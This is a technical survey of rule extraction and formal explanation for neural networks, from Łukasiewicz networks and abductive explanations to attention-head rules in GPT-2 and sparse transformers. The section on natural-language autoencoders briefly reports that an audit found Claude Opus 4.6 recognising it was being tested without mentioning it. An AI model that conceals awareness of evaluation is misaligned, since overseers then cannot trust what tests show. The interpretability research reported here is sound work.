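In a Łukasiewicz network, the trained weights represent a logical formula. Łukasiewicz logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1. "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y). For values of 0 and 1, these are the ordinary AND and OR. A neuron computes either formula exactly if it cuts off its output at 0 and 1 and has suitable whole-number weights. For example, with two inputs weighted 1, a bias of −1 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR.

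Whole-number weights don't guarantee that a neuron computes a simple AND or OR, however. For example, a neuron with three yes-or-no inputs, each weighted 1, and a bias of −1 computes "at least 2 of 3". The extraction program then has to break up the neuron or approximate it.

In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) tested three ways of forcing the weights to −1, 0 or 1 on six small data sets, with ten trials each. Only one of the resulting formulas needed no approximation. It classifies robots in an artificial task called MONK-3 by ruling out one body shape and one jacket colour, and it is right on 97.2% of test cases. The training method that produced it averaged only 71.4% on this task.

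The formula's errors more likely come from a missing rule than from noise in the labels, which is the cause Leandro gives. The standard definition of MONK-3 has a second term, for robots with a green jacket and a sword, which covers 12 of the 432 test cases (2.8%) that the first term misses.

Leandro also presents a heart-disease formula that uses five of 22 inputs and is right for 85% of test patients. But in the results table, the same training method averages 60.0% on that data set with no variation across ten trials, which is impossible if one of those trials reached 85%. The formula's accuracy therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

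### What the restrictions cost

The table compares the restricted networks with unrestricted ones. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method and task | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroRule*, eight tasks | 90.9% to 100% | higher, no figures given |
| González and colleagues, Boolean functions | about 99% or more | 100% |
| TT-rules (large), Compas | AUC 0.742 | AUC 0.732 |
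| TT-rules (large), income | AUC 0.906 | AUC 0.902 |
| TT-rules (large), home loans | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.800 |
| TT-rules (large), diabetes | 58.4% | 60.3% |
| TELL, bird species | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Łukasiewicz, six data sets | averages of 47% to 71% | not tested |

TT-rules lost almost no performance on most tabular datasets, but these results are for the large networks before shortening. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin, 2023) reports an average AUC of 0.986 for TT-rules on breast-cancer data, compared with 0.982 for ordinary deep networks. One TT-rules network with 24 rules reached 0.993.

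The Łukasiewicz networks probably lost a lot of accuracy. They averaged about 66% accuracy on mushrooms, whereas the short rule that Liu and colleagues extracted from an ordinary network was right for 99.7% of their specimens.

### Should readable networks replace later explanation?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Leandro takes up this argument. A formula extracted to approximate a network can be wrong in a systematic way that nobody notices. If the formula is itself the model, there is no approximation error, so an auditor can work from the formula alone.

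The opposing argument is that these rules explain a different model from the one people want to use. An inspector examining a bank's existing network learns little from a retrained version. Even a 1% change in accuracy can matter, because the rule refusing self-employed applicants over 80 affected only 0.1% of applicants. Retraining could remove that rule from the new network while the bank kept using the old one.

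This objection doesn't apply if the bank adopts the new network. Otherwise, the inspector has to measure the new rules' fidelity to the old network, as with any other approximation. The TELL layer can be used in a replacement network or as an approximation. *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) uses it to approximate part of a graph network that has already been trained.

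A model may also be only partly readable by design. In the bird test, TELL's rules refer to visual patterns that another network detects, and that network is as hard to read as before.

A rule set can be too long to read even when every unit in the network is readable. Parity on 20 inputs needs only 19 two-input blocks with two terms each, or 38 terms in total, but combining them into one DNF gives 524,288 terms. Voting can also produce long rule sets. If at least seven of 13 rules must hold, there are 1,716 ways to choose the seven, even if each rule is counted as a single term. Benamira and colleagues criticise an earlier network of logical units for producing millions of terms on the income data. Training therefore has to limit the size of the whole rule set as well as the number of inputs per unit.

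If the network can be replaced, it is also worth trying to learn rules without one. That worked better for the income data, where 16 rules were enough. Even for birds, when the inputs were visual attributes that another network had already recognised, TELL was only slightly more accurate than a directly learned rule list (92.4% of images against 91.2%), though a decision tree reached only 80.6%. The stronger reason to use a logic layer is that it can be trained together with the network that processes the images, which Ragno and colleagues note is impossible with ordinary trees and rule lists.

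## Explain one decision instead of the whole model

A bank can explain a loan refusal to an applicant without giving the rules for every other applicant. One term is enough if the applicant's answers satisfy it and it guarantees refusal whatever the other answers are. With n yes-or-no inputs, such a term has at most n conditions, however long the DNF is. For parity on 20 inputs, the DNF has 524,288 terms, but explaining one decision takes 20 conditions. For majority on 21 inputs, it takes at most 11.

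An *abductive explanation* is a term of this kind from which no condition can be removed without breaking the guarantee. It is a prime implicant that covers the input, either of the function if the output is "true" or of the function's negation if the output is "false". In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) give the example of a 30-year-old applicant with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the network approves everyone with a job and a good loan history, those two conditions explain the approval, and age and income are not needed.

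The three-input neuron doesn't fire on 0, 1, 0, and the explanation is "not x1 and not x3".

### Delete conditions one at a time

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with too many conditions and remove the unnecessary ones:

1. Write down all n conditions that describe the input.
2. Remove one, and ask a solver whether any input that meets the remaining conditions gets a different output.
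3. If the solver finds such an input, put the condition back. If it proves that there is none, leave the condition out.
4. Do the same for each of the other conditions.

For the neuron's input 1, 1, 1, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Condition removed | Conditions left | Can the output change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 and x3 | no, the sum is at least 2 | leave it out |
| x2 | x3 | yes, at 0, 0, 1 | put it back |
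| x3 | x2 | yes, at 0, 1, 0 | put it back |

The explanation is "x2 and x3". One pass is enough because later removals only let more inputs vary, so a condition that was necessary earlier stays necessary.

Starting with x3 and ending with x1 instead gives the single condition "x1". Both explanations are *minimal*, since no condition can be removed from either, but "x1" is the *shortest*.

For a network of ReLUs, the solver works with linear constraints and one on-off variable per hidden unit. It looks for an input that meets the remaining conditions and gives another class at least as high a score. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first try a faster test, which passes ranges of values through the network. In their example, freeing one input leaves the winning score between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges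 don't overlap, so they can drop the condition without running the solver. Freeing the other input gives ranges of 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5, which do overlap. Because the computed ranges may be wider than the true ones, the solver has to check that case.

With numeric inputs, these methods fix exact values. "Income is 5,000" applies to far fewer people than "income is over 4,000", so the explanation may be correct but cover few other people.

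### Why the shortest explanation is harder to find

The deletion algorithm needs n solver calls, and each call can be slow. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain a decision for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs.

| Model | Does this term guarantee the output? | Is there an explanation with at most k conditions? |
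|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a coNP-complete question, a counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but no known method quickly proves every "yes". To find the shortest explanation, a program has to search through sets of conditions and answer such a question for the sets it tries.

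A single neuron is easy to explain because its inputs act separately. One can rank them by how much each supports the current output and free the least important first, which is why the order x3, x2, x1 gave the shortest explanation above. A similar method works for *neural additive models*, which pass each input through its own small network and add up the results. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note that this takes a number of solver calls at most proportional to the number of inputs. But they prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once each small network can take several inputs, even if the number of inputs per network has a fixed limit.

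They get around this with a stricter test, which takes each small network's worst output separately, even if a shared input then has different values in different networks. Suppose two networks share x2. When x2 is 0, the networks output −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so an explanation can leave x2 out. The stricter test adds the two worst outputs, −2 and −2, gets −4 and keeps x2. Explanations that pass this test are always correct, but they can be longer than necessary.

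A more compact form of rule doesn't help here. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) allows any formula built from AND, OR and NOT as an explanation, and proves that one of the shortest is always an AND of conditions true of the case being explained. If a formula explains the decision, fixing the inputs it mentions at their current values keeps the formula true, so those values alone explain the decision. By the same argument, M-of-N rules and diagrams can't use fewer inputs either.

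Finding the shortest formula is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but it is only NP-complete when the model is a DNF and the output is "false", because a candidate formula then only has to contradict every term. Someone with a DNF for loan approvals can therefore explain refusals more easily. These explanations describe the DNF, so they are only as reliable as its match with the network.

### What solvers can manage

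The time needed to explain decisions grows quickly with network depth. Queiroz and colleagues explained a fixed set of credit decisions with 14 inputs, using networks with 16 units per layer. This took 32 seconds in total with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. Splitting the range of three inputs in half and solving each part separately cut the four-layer time to 3,867 seconds, but the same method slowed down the two-layer network.

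Gomes and colleagues explained how a network with six layers of eight units classified 20 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Their range test reduced the time per image from about seven and a half minutes to about two. Other architectures can be harder to explain. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), one version of the deletion algorithm took hours, so the researchers tried a different kind of solver.

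For larger networks, researchers usually weaken the guarantee by letting the free pixels change only slightly, for example by 5% of their range, instead of taking any value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) also merges similar units into a smaller network whose range of outputs always includes the original's output. An explanation that holds for the smaller network therefore holds for the original. If the program can't settle a condition using the smaller network, it splits some of the merged units. Merging cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, and from six and a half hours to less than three for traffic signs.

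Explanations with the weaker guarantee can still be hard to compute, and they can still be long. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) tried exact methods on a small residual network (one with shortcuts between layers) for colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, but these methods ran out of time or memory. An approximate method finished, but its explanations still fixed more than half of the pixels on average.

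*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes using a solver to check one circuit with three connections in a language model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The check covered 1,280 prompts chosen in advance, and the researchers first had to replace some of the model's components with programs. So solvers can give full guarantees for small networks on tables of data, but nothing close to that for a current language model.

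### One explanation among many

A decision can have exponentially many abductive explanations. If all 21 inputs of a majority function are true, any 11 of them guarantee the output, so there are 352,716 explanations of equal length. The deletion algorithm returns one of them, and the order of deletion determines which.

This matters if the person choosing the order has something to hide. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone who is over 80 and self-employed, and also everyone with unpaid debts. If an applicant fits both descriptions, the bank can truthfully give "unpaid debts" as the explanation and leave out age. An inspector can test one attribute with a single solver call, by freeing it and fixing everything else. If the output can change, the attribute is in every explanation. If it can't, at least one explanation leaves the attribute out, but others may still include it. Trying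 to delete the suspicious attribute last makes it more likely to appear in the explanation, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Explanations can also be long. Boumazouza and colleagues used an existing method to compute minimal explanations for a digit network with two hidden layers of ten units, and these averaged 280 of the 784 pixels. When the same method started from their own approximate result, the average fell to 224, which is still far more than three conditions. These explanations also cover only images that differ slightly in the free pixels, so they are not rules that someone could apply to a new image.

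Explanations are long partly because the solver counts inputs that never occur as counterexamples. Excluding these inputs can shorten an explanation, just as it can shorten the terms of a minimum DNF.

To learn what to change, applicants need a *contrastive reason* rather than an abductive explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses this term for a set of inputs that would alter the output if they took other values. When the neuron's input is 0, 1, 0, changing either x1 or x3 makes it fire. Barceló and colleagues show that deciding whether at most k changes can alter the output is NP-complete for networks but takes polynomial time for a single neuron.

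### A collection of explanations is not a global rule set

Each explanation of a decision produces a term, which is correct about the network if the solver covered all possible inputs. The terms for "true" decisions then form a DNF that never outputs "true" when the network outputs "false", but it can miss "true" inputs that nobody explained. Explaining every "true" input would cover those too, but it would bring back the size problem.

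The refusal rule for self-employed applicants over 80 affected ten of 10,000 past applicants, too few for most rule learners to keep. The deletion algorithm can still find it, because it doesn't depend on how common a case is. Given one of those ten applicants, it returns "over 80 and self-employed" if nothing else about the applicant guarantees refusal. But an inspector who explains the decisions for 100 randomly chosen applicants has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the ten. Single-decision explanations are therefore most useful when someone already has a suspicious case, such as one that led to a complaint.

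### Accept some error for a shorter term

*Anchors*, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for a term that keeps the output the same with high probability rather than with certainty. It estimates the probability by running the model on sampled inputs, so it needs no solver and works on any classifier.

When all 21 inputs to a majority vote are "true", it takes 11 conditions to guarantee the output. If the other votes are random, seven conditions keep the output "true" 97% of the time, and three keep it "true" 76% of the time. Allowing 5% error saves four conditions, but a term within the reading limit of three would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

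Bassan and colleagues used a solver to check how often Anchors' terms guaranteed the output when the pixels a term left free could change only slightly. They tested 100 images per data set.

| Images | Anchors: guaranteed | Anchors: time | Solver-based method: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 0.6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 1.2 seconds | 20 minutes |
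| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 0.1 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The solver-based explanations were all guaranteed to have no counterexamples. The comparison is harsh on Anchors, because a single counterexample counts as a failure and Anchors is designed only to be right with high probability. A term that holds for 99% of inputs may be good enough for an applicant who wants a rough reason, but not for an inspector, because an explanation with an error allowance of 5% can miss a rule that affects one applicant in a thousand.

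The probability also depends on how the program draws its samples, and varying each input separately has the same drawback as in TREPAN.

### Build global rules from single decisions

One can train a rule learner on the explanations instead of listing them. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026) does this for graph classifiers. On the Cora dataset, for example, the model assigns each scientific paper to a subject based on the words in that paper and in papers up to two citation links away.

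The method first finds an abductive explanation for every paper. A typical condition in an explanation is that a specific neighbouring paper contains a specific word. The method then replaces the neighbour's identity with its distance, so the condition becomes "a paper one link away contributes this word to the explanation". Finally, it trains a decision tree with a maximum depth of 12 on these conditions to predict the model's output.

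The table extends the earlier comparison on Cora to three other data sets. LogicXGNN is the older method in that comparison.

| Data set | New method: fidelity, rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity, rules | New method: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100%, 6 | 100%, 4 | 2.5 |
| Cora | 90.7%, 77 | 78.6%, 318 | 8.1 |
| Citeseer | 83.5%, 72 | 76.6%, 445 | 9.5 |
| PubMed | 99.9%, 31 | 69.7%, 153 | 4.2 |

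The rule sets are probably small because the explanations removed words that weren't needed for a decision before the tree could split on them, and because dropping the neighbours' identities let many papers share the same conditions. On Cora, the ten most widely applicable rules cover 80% of the papers, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed without a test that skips the explanation step. The comparison also puts LogicXGNN at a disadvantage, because its developers built and tested it for classifying whole graphs rather than single items. The PubMed result of 99.9% needs checking too, since the paper gives the same figure for the model's own accuracy.

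The individual explanations were much longer than the rules, with a median of 32 conditions on Cora and 292 on PubMed, and a maximum of 45,288. The explanations guarantee the output if words are removed from the papers but not if words are added, and the final rules have no guarantee.

The rules are also harder to use than their number suggests. Their conditions refer to words in the explanation, not just words in the paper, so a reader has to run the model and the deletion algorithm before applying them to a new paper. Because that algorithm starts from the class the model has chosen, the tree's inputs already depend on the answer it has to predict. This makes high fidelity easier to reach than with rules about the words themselves.

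The model was unusually easy to explain because a simple graph convolution has no hidden units with thresholds and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the words. Checking whether a condition can be dropped therefore takes only addition, as with a single neuron. Explaining a deep network would mean running a solver for each of Cora's 2,708 papers, which would take almost four days at the two minutes per explanation that Gomes and colleagues needed for their small digit network. The alternative is to train a simple graph convolution to imitate the deep network and explain that instead, but the rules would then describe the imitation, and its errors would add to those of the rules.

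## Extract rules from a language model

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The most obvious conditions for its rules have the form "token 12 is 'If'". A text of 64 tokens allows about 3.2 million such conditions, and even simple rules written with them are long. For example, the rule "'If' comes before 'then'" needs 2,016 terms, one for each pair of positions.

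Conditions on the network's internal numbers are no easier to read. GPT-2 small represents each token as 768 numbers, which every layer updates, but a condition such as "number 412 is above 0.3" means nothing to a reader. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons in ordinary language models activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

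### Features as conditions

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate the concepts. It rewrites a token's list of numbers, x, as a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₙ·dₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, and each f is zero or positive. Training penalises both a poor match with x and large values of f, so only a few of the f's are above zero for any one token. Each d is called a *feature*. Feature 7 is active when f₇ is above zero, so "feature 7 is active" is a yes-or-no condition. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. If one feature is active for all Canadian cities, a single rule can cover Montreal, Vancouver and the rest.

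The analyst chooses the features, just as they choose the thresholds for ages and blood values, and the choice of features affects the length of the rules. Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders are necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A rule might therefore be able to use conditions like "this neuron is above its 97th percentile", although the paper found that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

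### One attention head as an OR of rules

GPT-2 small is a *transformer*, a network that alternates between *attention* layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *feed-forward* layers, which process each token separately. Each of its 12 attention layers has 12 *heads*, which work in parallel. Many studies trace which features influenced which others on a single prompt, but treat the attention as given. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledges that this omits how the model computes attention.

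In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe an attention head on every text. They trained a separate autoencoder on each head's output, with 2,048 features per head. The 24,576 input features came from an existing autoencoder.

For the current token, a head gives every token so far a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds up the information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Two scores, both calculated from the model's weights and the features, determine whether an output feature becomes active:

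- The *attention score* of a pair of features measures how much a token with the first feature attracts attention when the current token has the second.
- The *value score* of an earlier token's feature measures how much it raises the output feature once it has attention.

If both scores are high, the pair gives a rule such as "'If' earlier and 'then' now". Friedman and colleagues call this a *skip-gram* rule, because it allows any words in between. There are 24,576² pairs, about 604 million, so they narrowed the search:

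1. Take the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores.
2. For each one, take the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. This gives 10,000 candidate pairs.
3. Rank the candidates, either by weights or by gradients. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. The gradient-based ranking measures, on some example texts, how quickly the output feature changes when the pair's attention score changes slightly.
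4. Keep the best pairs and join them with OR.

Each term in the resulting DNF has two conditions. For one first-layer feature, "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score is 0.132 with "then" and 0.088 with "you". The products are 0.018 and 0.012, so "If ... then" ranks above "If ... you". The "If ... then" rule alone explains most of the feature's behaviour. Another feature responds to texts about cars and needs a longer list, with rules such as "vehicle ... cruise" and "truck ... seat".

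Some of these lists could be much shorter in another form. If each of ten words for vehicles combines with the same ten words about driving, the DNF has 100 terms. Writing the same rule as "one of these ten words earlier, and one of those ten now" takes only 20 conditions.

### How well 100 rules describe a feature

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each of the 144 heads. For each feature, the test set contained about 50 texts that activated it strongly and 50 random texts that did not activate it. The rules had to predict which texts activated the feature. *Precision* is the share of texts labeled "active" that are active, and *recall* is the share of active texts that are labeled "active." The F1 score combines the two.

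Larger rule sets matched the features better. The gradient-based ranking reached a higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based one, but its precision was lower. Friedman and colleagues judged that about 100 rules described a majority of the features well, but they report the scores as curves and set no cut-off for "well". Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules, which they suggest may be partly due to the autoencoder's features.

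The test is also easier than real use. It leaves out weak activations and contains few texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. Half the test texts are active, whereas most features are rarely active in ordinary text. Suppose the rules match 90% of active tokens and 10% of inactive ones. On a balanced test, their precision is 90%. If the feature is active on only one token in 100, the rules match 90 active tokens and 990 inactive ones in every 10,000, and precision falls to about 8%.

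Even if the 100 rules were perfect, they would be more than five times the reading limit of 18, and they describe only one of a head's 2,048 features.

### Absence and counting

An OR of skip-gram rules has no negated conditions, so adding words before the current token can make it true but never false. This is a limitation because real attention features don't always work this way. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a new word can take weight away from the others.

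For example, one first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, and its main rule is "'://' earlier and 'com' now". But "twitter" in the address suppresses the feature. "Twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), and its value score is slightly negative. Friedman and colleagues call this an *absence rule*. The term needs a third condition, "not 'twitter' earlier", to express it.

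To estimate how common such distractors are, the researchers checked only the best pair for each feature. They found a distractor for most features, and more often in later layers. For the first layer, the paper gives the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. The researchers also tested first-layer features by adding the distracting word to the start of matching texts. The output feature weakened with each extra copy, up to the four they tried, so even a rule that requires the distractor to be absent is a simplification.

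Someone who names features from their most active texts would probably miss this, because those texts are the ones without the distractor.

Other features depend on how often a word occurs. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. If it required at least three occurrences in 64 tokens, a DNF would need 41,664 terms, one for each choice of three positions, while an M-of-N rule would need one line. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting features, but did not search for them systematically.

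Two conditions per term may also be too few. A head can respond to "If ... then" only when the two words are close together, so the rule needs a third condition on distance. The search also looks for a single feature that both attracts attention and supplies the information, so it would miss a rule that uses a different feature for each. For instance, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position, then pass on whether that token is an adjective.

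### How the rules grow from layer to layer

The conditions in a first-layer rule correspond to tokens, so a reader can check them against the text. In later layers, the conditions are features that earlier layers compute. To express a later rule in tokens, we have to substitute the earlier rules into it, as DeepRED did for small networks.

Suppose every feature is an OR of 100 rules with two conditions each. Each condition in a second-layer rule then has 100 possible replacements, so one rule expands to 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms. The feature has 100 such rules, so it expands to 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 terms with four conditions each. In general, a feature in layer L expands to 100^(2ᴸ − 1) terms with 2ᴸ conditions each.

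| Layer of the feature | Terms | Conditions per term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| 12 | 10⁸¹⁹⁰ | 4,096 |

These are upper bounds before any simplification. At layer 8, the bound passes the number of possible 64-token texts (about 10³⁰¹), so most of the terms in the last row must be redundant or impossible to satisfy.

Absence rules can make the growth worse. If feature A is an OR of 100 rules with two conditions each, "not feature A" is true only when all 100 rules fail. Each rule fails when either of its conditions is false, so expanding this single negated condition into DNF can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰.

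The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Friedman and colleagues point out that ignoring these layers gives only approximate and incomplete descriptions.

Most of this growth disappears if the second-layer rules refer to first-layer features by name instead of spelling out those features' rules. The 100 rules for a second-layer feature have two conditions each, so they use at most 200 first-layer features, each with 100 rules of its own. The total is at most 20,100 rules with two conditions each, instead of a million terms with four. Adding layers then adds rules instead of multiplying them. At 100 rules per feature, all 294,912 output features of GPT-2 small's attention heads would need about 29 million rules, which software could search.

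However, the names must be accurate, and errors still build up across layers. Suppose the rules for each feature find 90% of its activations, and misses are independent. A second-layer rule works only if the rules for both of its conditions work, so recall falls to 0.9³, or about 73%. With a third layer, it falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Recall would be higher for features that can become active in several ways.

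### Reading Boolean structure from the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) worked in the opposite direction by training small networks on known DNFs and looking for the terms in the weights. Their main example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLUs and one output. The target is an OR of eight terms. Each term has two conditions, such as "x3 and x11", and each input appears in exactly one term.

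The network spreads the term "x3 and x11" over six neurons, most of which also serve other terms, although it has twice as many neurons as it needs to give each term its own. Neuron 4 serves four terms, so it responds about the same to "x3 and x11", which is a term, as to "x3 and x4", which is not. Extracting rules from that neuron alone would give the false term "x3 and x4". The two pairs can be distinguished only across the whole layer, where x3 and x11 share six neurons that raise the output and x3 and x4 share only two. Another neuron lowers the output when x3 and x4 are both true.

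Inputs that belong to the same term therefore have similar patterns of weights. Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the one whose pattern was most similar. When the network had seen enough examples to learn the function well, this almost always recovered the whole formula without running the network. The method relies on knowing that the formula consists of separate pairs.

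They also trained networks with 32 inputs on DNFs with four conditions per term. Networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons began to make training errors when the DNF had about as many terms as the network had hidden neurons. This suggests that a layer's width limits how many unrelated terms it can learn. The DNF can still be much longer than the layer is wide if its terms are related, since a single neuron can compute majority, which has a long DNF.

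Nearly all of these networks had one hidden layer. Adler and colleagues speculate that a soft form of Boolean logic underlies much of what larger networks do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of logical structure in a real language model. It sorted the connections in one circuit, which identifies which of two people a sentence refers to, into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Components acting as AND gates almost always combined inputs with different functions. For example, one kind of head required input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that tracks the previous token. ADDER gates make a DNF long because they sum their inputs.

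### Language models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and limited them to few connections from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with the same prediction error.

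One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

These are in effect two rules: "if the string opened with a double quote, close it with a double quote", and the same for single quotes.

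A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It applies a counting rule by averaging the output of an opening-bracket detector over the whole text and comparing the average with a threshold. Because the circuit uses an average instead of a total, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

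Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit, and they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

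The main obstacle is scale. Gao and colleagues could not easily go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have early results from training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer. The sparse model's circuits would then explain the ordinary model only as far as the imitation is faithful, as with the bank's retrained network.

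### Rules compared with descriptions in English

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a shift towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

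*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One language model turns an activation into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 is far larger than any model from which researchers have extracted attention rules.

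However, training directly rewards descriptions for helping the second model, not for being true. The two models could in principle come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader. The auditors therefore used other methods to confirm their findings.

The main advantage of rules is that anyone can test them without interpretation. The description "This feature is active at the end of web addresses" fits most examples, but it is unclear whether it covers "twitter.com". The rule "'://' earlier and 'com' now" predicts that the feature will be active there, and running the model shows that the prediction is wrong. A program can check a rule this way on millions of texts.

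English descriptions can be tested too, but a person or a model has to judge whether each text fits. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions of neurons to a language model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, when the alternative was random text. As with the attention rules, random text contains few near misses. A wrong prediction could come from the description or the judge, whereas a rule with exact conditions always gives the same prediction for the same text.

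*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tried a format between the two. Its patterns can require an exact string, any form of a word, or any word from a category such as colours, and can combine these in sequence or as alternatives. Language models wrote patterns and ordinary descriptions for features of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. The patterns were about as accurate as the descriptions and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. A judge must still decide whether a word belongs to a category.

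A program can also replace the part of the model it describes, which is a stricter test than predicting activations. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that predict where each attention head attends. The predictions overlapped with the real attention by 69% on average in GPT-2 small and 79% in a three-billion-weight version of Llama. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%.

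Many of the heads that were easiest to replace do very little. In TinyLlama, one of the models tested, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads was no worse than replacing them with programs. The programs were clearly better only once more important heads were included. The programs also explain only where a head attends, while the original weights still determine what information it passes on.

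An auditor could combine the two approaches by using English descriptions to find a suspicious feature, then extracting rules for that feature and the ones it depends on. Under the earlier assumptions, a second-layer feature would need at most 20,100 rules, compared with 29 million for all the heads. But the features that matter in an audit probably lie in later layers, where Friedman and colleagues' rules were least accurate even in GPT-2 small.

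## Check that the rules match the network

A short, readable rule set can still misrepresent the network. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most simplified models only have to agree with the original on a finite set of inputs, while a faithful one has to agree on every input in the domain. Testing can establish agreement on a finite set, but establishing it for the whole domain takes a complete truth table or a proof.

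### Find out how the rules combine

The same printed rules can give different outputs, depending on the procedure that settles overlaps. Suppose an extraction program returns three rules for a bank's network:

- Rule 1: if over 80 and self-employed, refuse
- Rule 2: if income is over 4,000, approve
- Rule 3: if income is over 4,000 and the loan history is good, approve

An 82-year-old self-employed applicant with an income of 5,000 and a good loan history matches all three.

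| Procedure | Output for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | approve, by two votes to one |
| Weighted vote, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 | refuse, by 3 to 2 |
| First matching rule | refuse |
| DNF for refusals (Rule 1), otherwise approve | refuse |
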